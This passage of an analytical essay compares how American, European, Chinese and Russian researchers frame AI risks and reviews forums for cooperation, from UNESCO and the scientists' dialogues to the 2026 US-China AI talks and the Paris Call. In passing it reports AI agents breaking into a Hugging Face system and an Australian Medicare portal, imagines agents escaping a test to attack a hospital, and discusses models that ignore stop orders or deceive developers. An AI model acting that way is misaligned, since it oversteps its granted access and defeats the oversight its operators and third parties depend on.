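Asking scholars directly would be simpler, but existing surveys include too few from outside the West. Of the 211 experts who told Saeri and colleagues where they were based, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and only 17 in Asia. If half of those 17 named a particular risk, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points either way. A survey would need nearly 400 scholars from each of two countries to reliably detect a ten-point difference between them, and it would also have to record their disciplines.

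## How to use the comparison in international safety cooperation

A group planning joint work on AI safety can begin before anyone has settled why the research communities differ. The organisers mostly need to know which dangers participants would recognise, what terms they use for those dangers, and who could address them.

### Sorting the risks

1. Describe each risk as an event. "A developer can't shut down its own model" works better than "AI safety", which a Chinese reader may take to include censorship.
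2. For each community, find authors who discuss that event and write down their own terms for it. Note their disciplines and roughly how many there are, because one philosopher isn't a national position.
3. List who could act on the risk. A computer scientist can test a model, but only a defence ministry can change how a missile force uses one.
4. Ask what each side would count as success, and sort the risk by the answers.
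5. Choose a forum that includes people who can act, and a small first task whose result outsiders can check.

A risk is shared if both sides want the same result and describe the problem in much the same way. It is shared under different names if they want the same result but use different terms for the problem. It is opposed if the result one side wants is the harm the other side fears. Many risks have to be split into parts before they fit one of these categories.

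The table applies the procedure to five risks. It is based on the texts in the earlier sections rather than a count, so a good count could change the second column, particularly for Russia.

| Risk | Who names it, and how | Who can act | Result | Forum and first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | English-speaking and European authors as "loss of control", Chinese authors as "uncontrollability" (不可控性), a few Russian philosophers under "existential security" | AI companies, government testers | Shared under different names | Scientific dialogues: run one shutdown test on each side's models |
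| Help with biological weapons | English-speaking, European and Chinese authors as "misuse"; Russian authors write more generally about terrorists using AI | AI companies, DNA suppliers, health and security agencies | Shared | Testing institutes: agree how to measure a model's help to a novice |
| Privacy | All four, as "privacy" | Companies, data protection authorities | Shared for companies' use of data, opposed for state surveillance | Standards bodies: test whether models leak personal data |
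| AI-made propaganda | English-speaking and European authors as "false information", Chinese authors as "ideological security", Russian authors as "information" or "psychological" security | Online platforms, media regulators, intelligence agencies | Opposed | Standards bodies: make labels for AI-made content compatible |
| Military use | All four, as escalation or an arms race; also "cognitive warfare" in China | Heads of state, defence ministries | Shared for nuclear launch, opposed for autonomous weapons | Official talks: define human control of a nuclear launch |

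The phrase "loss of control" needs the most clarification. Zhang Bo thinks engineers have already lost control of today's models, which is a much broader use of the phrase than the one in the EU's Code of Practice. People at a meeting could all agree that loss of control is serious but mean different problems. To avoid this, each side could test its own models by giving them a long task, telling them to stop halfway, and publishing how often they carried on. Nobody would have to hand over a model, and results from Shanghai and London would be comparable.

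AI help with biological weapons is the easiest case for cooperation, because an engineered virus could spread to every country, including the one it came from. But a good set of test questions would partly reveal how to make a weapon, so testers can share their method and keep the questions secret. For example, they might give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task, with half using only a search engine and half also using an AI model. If ten people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 40%. Countries that agreed on this measure could compare results without exchanging dangerous information.

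Privacy is a leading concern in both Chinese and European papers, and scholars in both places object when companies misuse or leak personal data. But few Chinese articles criticise the government's own surveillance cameras, and a European group that put police surveillance on the agenda might well lose its Chinese partners. Testing whether a model repeats people's addresses from its training data would suit both sides. The organisers should admit that this would leave out the part of the problem that many human rights lawyers care about most.

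The comparison also has to distinguish between military uses of AI. Hardly anyone argues for letting software start a nuclear war, but some governments don't want to give up weapons that choose their own targets. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on such weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against it.

The choice of forum depends on how ready a question is. Definitions and test methods suit a Track 2 dialogue, in which scholars or former officials from different countries talk without speaking for their governments. Participants can try out an idea and drop it without embarrassing anyone. But they can't commit a government to anything, so they need a way to pass their results to officials who can.

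### Why propaganda is the hard case

If an American company's chatbot gives a user in Chengdu an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, most American scholars would call this free speech. A Chinese scholar of ideological security might say that the foreign company has breached China's information sovereignty by showing a hostile story to a Chinese citizen. If a Chinese chatbot tells a student in Ohio that nothing much happened there, the American scholars would call that propaganda, while the Chinese scholar might call it the correct view of history.

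Both sides know what the chatbots wrote but disagree about who may decide what people read, so more evidence wouldn't settle the dispute. A treaty that left the decision to each state would satisfy Beijing and Moscow by allowing what many English-speaking scholars fear. Loss of control over AI is different because neither side wants it.

Democracies also disagree with each other in this dispute. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and many American lawyers would find such a ban hard to reconcile with the US Constitution.

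UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI was making false information spread much faster, and that warring sides who dispute the basic facts won't be able to make peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Every Council member could endorse that warning but take it to be about another member's disinformation.

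A more promising approach is to set rules based on how content was made rather than on its message. China has required labels on AI-made text, images, sound and video since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires people to disclose deepfakes. Engineers could make each system's labels readable by the other's software without deciding whether any particular video is true.

Even a common labelling standard isn't neutral. Under the Chinese rules, the hidden part of the label identifies the company that provided the AI service and gives the content a reference number. That helps investigators trace a fraud, but it could also help the police find whoever made a satirical video of an official. A common label should therefore show that AI made something without showing who asked for it. A labelling standard also won't stop governments from running their own covert influence campaigns.

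### Cooperation without shared values

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that countries can work together on AI without first agreeing on values. The paper is an example of such cooperation, since its co-authors include Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" argues that misunderstanding and mistrust prevent cooperation more than real differences in values do. For example, Western writers often describe China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, although it has mostly been a patchwork of local schemes and blacklists. The paper also argues that people can support the same practical measure for different reasons. A European lawyer and a Chinese official could agree on a test for a medical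 AI system without discussing their reasons. The lawyer might want it because patients have a right to safe treatment, and the official because accidents cause public anger.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues ask scholars to work out which problems need global standards and where local variation does no harm. They also recommend translating important documents, holding conferences in different regions, exchanging researchers and setting joint research agendas.

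Smallpox eradication offers some evidence that countries can work together against a threat they both recognize while disagreeing about politics. American and Soviet health officials cooperated on it during the Cold War, while their governments disagreed about communism and aimed nuclear missiles at each other.

The main objection is that claims of sovereignty block the inspection and data sharing that serious agreements need. A country that promises to limit its most dangerous models has to let inspectors check, and they may need to see the model, its training records and the data centre. A government that treats these as matters of national security will refuse. Satellites can photograph a data centre, as they can a missile silo, but they can't show what its computers are running. The objection applies to the United States as well as to China and Russia, since no American administration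 is likely to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose two countries each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on a promise it can't check. By contrast, a country that learns a more reliable way to test its own models benefits even if its rival ignores the method.

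A good first task is one that each side would still want to do if the other cheated, such as developing test methods, translating terms or sharing warnings about accidents. Limits on training don't meet this standard, so they will need inspection or some technical substitute. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues are persuasive about the first kind of task, but agreement on values would not solve the problem with training limits, because two countries with identical values could still suspect each other of cheating.

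### What UNESCO's wording settled

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states, including China and Russia. The United States had left the agency and did not vote.

An early draft listed "living in harmony and peace" among its values. Zeng Yi had argued for harmony, but the final version says "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The word "harmony" has political associations in China, where the Communist Party made the "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s and internet users began calling censored posts "harmonised". A delegate could therefore object to the word without objecting to the philosophy.

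The revised text keeps much of Zeng's idea, describing humans as part of a greater whole and mentioning the connections between living creatures and their environment. The compromise gave each side something to support, so the recommendation could pass.

The wording could not determine what governments would do. In the same document, the member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China supported this but kept its camera networks. Its officials can argue that cameras used to catch thieves are not "mass surveillance". The recommendation is not binding, and there is no court to decide whether they are right.

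When a word's associations cause a disagreement, negotiators can often resolve it by choosing another word. If the disagreement is about a practice that one side intends to continue, new wording only postpones the argument. It helps to ask each delegation, before drafting starts, to name one thing it currently does that the proposed sentence would forbid.

### The scientists' statements

In May 2023, Chinese and Western scientists, including Zeng Yi and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford, produced a more detailed statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin were among those who signed it.

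The Ditchley group worried mainly about misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it. They asked governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, and asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No leading company is known to have met that target. Registration has made more progress, since the EU requires developers to notify the Commission of the most powerful models and China requires many AI service providers to file with its internet regulator. But the two registers serve different purposes, and it is hard to credit the Ditchley statement with either.

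A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five "red lines". AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers about their abilities. These lines are much easier to test than a general call for safety. But the one on cyberattacks covers attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, so people could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents crossed it at Hugging Face.

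At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that countries prepare jointly for AI emergencies. At the fourth, in Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on deceptive models and human control. The American and Chinese governments agreed to an incident line two years after the Venice meeting. The scientists may have made the idea familiar to officials, but officials would probably have thought of it anyway after the break-ins of summer 2026.

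Many of the same people attend these meetings, so the four statements are weaker evidence that China and the West agree than four independent statements would be. The Chinese participants are mostly computer scientists, with a few policy scholars. Few professors from schools of Marxism take part, though they write much of the Chinese literature on AI and ideology. This makes it easier to agree on loss of control, but it also means the dialogues have little to offer on propaganda.

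The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from an April meeting of more than 100 people, including researchers from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The participants divided technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They looked for work that rivals would share out of self-interest, much as competing aircraft makers share information about crashes. The agenda is probably the best model for a first task, because it passes the test about cheating. But it is only a research agenda, and its organisers had no money to distribute and no power to enforce it.

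### The safety report and the UN panel

Two weeks after Ditchley, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that recognised frontier AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain didn't invite Russia.

The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. They cover malicious use (including biological weapons and fake content), malfunctions (including loss of control), and wider effects on jobs, privacy and society. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second, while China continued to take part.

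The report has probably done more for a common vocabulary than any joint declaration. Xiao Qian's use of it in Beijing is a small example, because scholars in Beijing and London who cite the same tests can argue with each other about what those tests mean. The report also covers both bias and extinction, so readers who care about either can find their subject in it. It doesn't recommend policies, so reading it doesn't commit anyone to act.

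The UN has since created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals and are to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. Governments can discuss that evidence in a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In his November speech, Guterres said the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from".

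The panel is more representative than the Bletchley report, and China prefers it. In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. But the government with the most advanced AI companies opposed the panel's appointments. Because the panel's mandate excludes military AI, it is the wrong forum for discussing weapons, though it is a good one for privacy or for evidence about loss of control.

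### The American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no regular dialogue followed.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes concern in both countries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April. Few details of the talks were public in July. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, defended the talks as a way to see what China was doing, understand its vulnerabilities and perhaps exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptical US senators, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to disclose very little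 in the talks.

The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage of this forum is that senior officials attend and want results. But trade negotiators don't run safety tests, and they may be tempted to exchange a safety concession for one on tariffs or chips.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, China and the US agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces. It reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

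The two governments used different names for the subject. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and its "risks and benefits". The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, but most researchers reserve it for machines far more intelligent than people. A Chinese engineer who reads an American promise about "super intelligence" could easily conclude that it doesn't apply to any existing AI.

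The risks each side mentions overlap only partly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, human authority over important decisions, and incident alerts. A Chinese commentary on the agreement, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (roughly, "Jointly promoting the healthy development of global AI"), begins with false information, leaks of private data, discrimination and malicious misuse, but later proposes that the two countries work on keeping systems controllable and dealing with sudden dangers. These later proposals are the best opening for cooperation, and someone who read only the first list would miss them.

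### What the incident line still needs

If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers in Wuhan, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American addresses. Officials in Washington could call to explain that it was an accident and that engineers were shutting the agents down.

The call would help only if the Chinese side had reason to believe the caller, since a deliberate attacker would give the same explanation. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, who answers the phone, what facts the caller must provide and what happens next. These facts might include the time the agents escaped, the addresses they used and evidence that they had stopped. The Chinese side could check some of them against its own records without seeing the model.

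None of this was public in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the American think tank Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

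Washington also has to hear about the accident before it can warn anyone. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. A hotline between governments can't carry a warning until a company reports the incident, so a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours may be more useful than the hotline.

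Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue there would cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview afterwards, he announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

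However, "involved" is a weak word, because it covers even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The most detailed public account is also Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives most prominence to strategic stability and trade.

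Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent maintained that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement. That is plausible because each side has its own reasons to keep the agreement, including not wanting software to start a war by mistake. Competition is more likely to hinder shared testing, which depends on engineers and computing power that the two governments are trying to keep from each other.

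Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026), published just before the Washington summit, recommended low expectations but not zero. The results so far fit that advice. The two governments have gone from one meeting in 2024 to several in one year, and they have identified a problem that a phone line could help with. As far as the public record shows, they have not agreed on a definition, a test or a threshold. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a published threshold for incident reports would be better evidence of progress than another statement of principle.

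### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control, but contains nothing specific on discrimination, privacy or propaganda. These priorities are surprisingly close to those of English-speaking safety researchers, given that the document began in Europe.

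The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public collection of test methods and results, and ways to shut down models that remain within the developers' control. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents, but committed only to exploring whether a new mechanism for this would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The text supports this, since it sets no deadlines and no risk limits that would force a company to stop.

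The two lists of signatories to the Call differ, possibly because it is open to new signatories. The Dutch government names nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The Canadian list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) has six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, among them Bengio's non-profit LawZero. Neither list includes the American, Chinese or Russian government, or any Chinese company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the signatories include some of the people who can act on loss of control.

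China may be wary of such groups in any case. A week later, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about a different AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had signed. She objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Organisers who want Chinese scientists to adopt the Paris test methods might do better to present them through the UN panel or a technical standards body, where using them wouldn't look like joining a Western group.

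Guterres made a broader proposal on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

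Sharing reports of near misses is a realistic goal for one year. Independent oversight is unrealistic in that time if it means inspecting American and Chinese laboratories, which both governments now refuse to allow. The framework is more likely to succeed if negotiators handle the two separately, so that disagreement over inspections doesn't delay incident reporting.

The table of five risks leaves out technological sovereignty, a demand made at the Bridgetown summit and a subject that European and Russian scholars also discuss. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power. A shared pool could let smaller countries test models themselves, giving them a practical reason to join a safety framework that might otherwise look like a way for rich countries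 to protect their lead.

### Where Russian researchers take part

Russia is present mainly where membership is open to every state.

| Forum | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Not a member at the time | Supported it | Supported it |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Scientists | Scientists | No known participants |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Backed the 2025 edition, not the 2026 one | Took part | Absent |
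| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Two members, though the government voted against | Two members | One member |
| American and Chinese talks, 2026 | Took part | Took part | Absent |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Companies only | Absent | Absent |

The Russian member of the UN panel is Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI regulation at the bank Sber. Russian diplomats also attend the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where they oppose a binding treaty. Russian scholars cooperate with colleagues in the BRICS countries, as in Evgeny Pashentsev's report on psychological security. That work is mostly about manipulation and propaganda, with little on losing control of AI.

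Russian researchers' absence elsewhere has more to do with the invasion of Ukraine than with the risks they study. Many Western universities cut institutional ties with Russian ones in 2022. Russian researchers also build few frontier models, so a dialogue about testing those models can take place without them.

A dialogue about nuclear weapons needs to include Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. An agreement between the United States and China on human control over launch decisions leaves Russia out. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China in November 2026 and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Human control would be a natural subject for any further talks between the three.

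Scholars could probably start most easily with the arms control specialists who kept meeting through earlier crises, for example at the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. Masloboev and Tsygichko already treat failures of autonomous systems as a cause of escalation, so the organizers of a Track 2 meeting on false alarms wouldn't need to persuade Russian participants that the problem exists. Philosophers such as Baeva and Belobragina could contribute to work on extinction, and translating their articles would cost very little.

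Organisers should check the legal position before they send invitations. Russian law makes it an offence to take part in the activities of a foreign organisation that the authorities have declared "undesirable", and sanctions may prevent a Western host from paying a Russian institute. A meeting under the UN's name, or in a country that both sides can visit, would reduce the danger to the people who accept.
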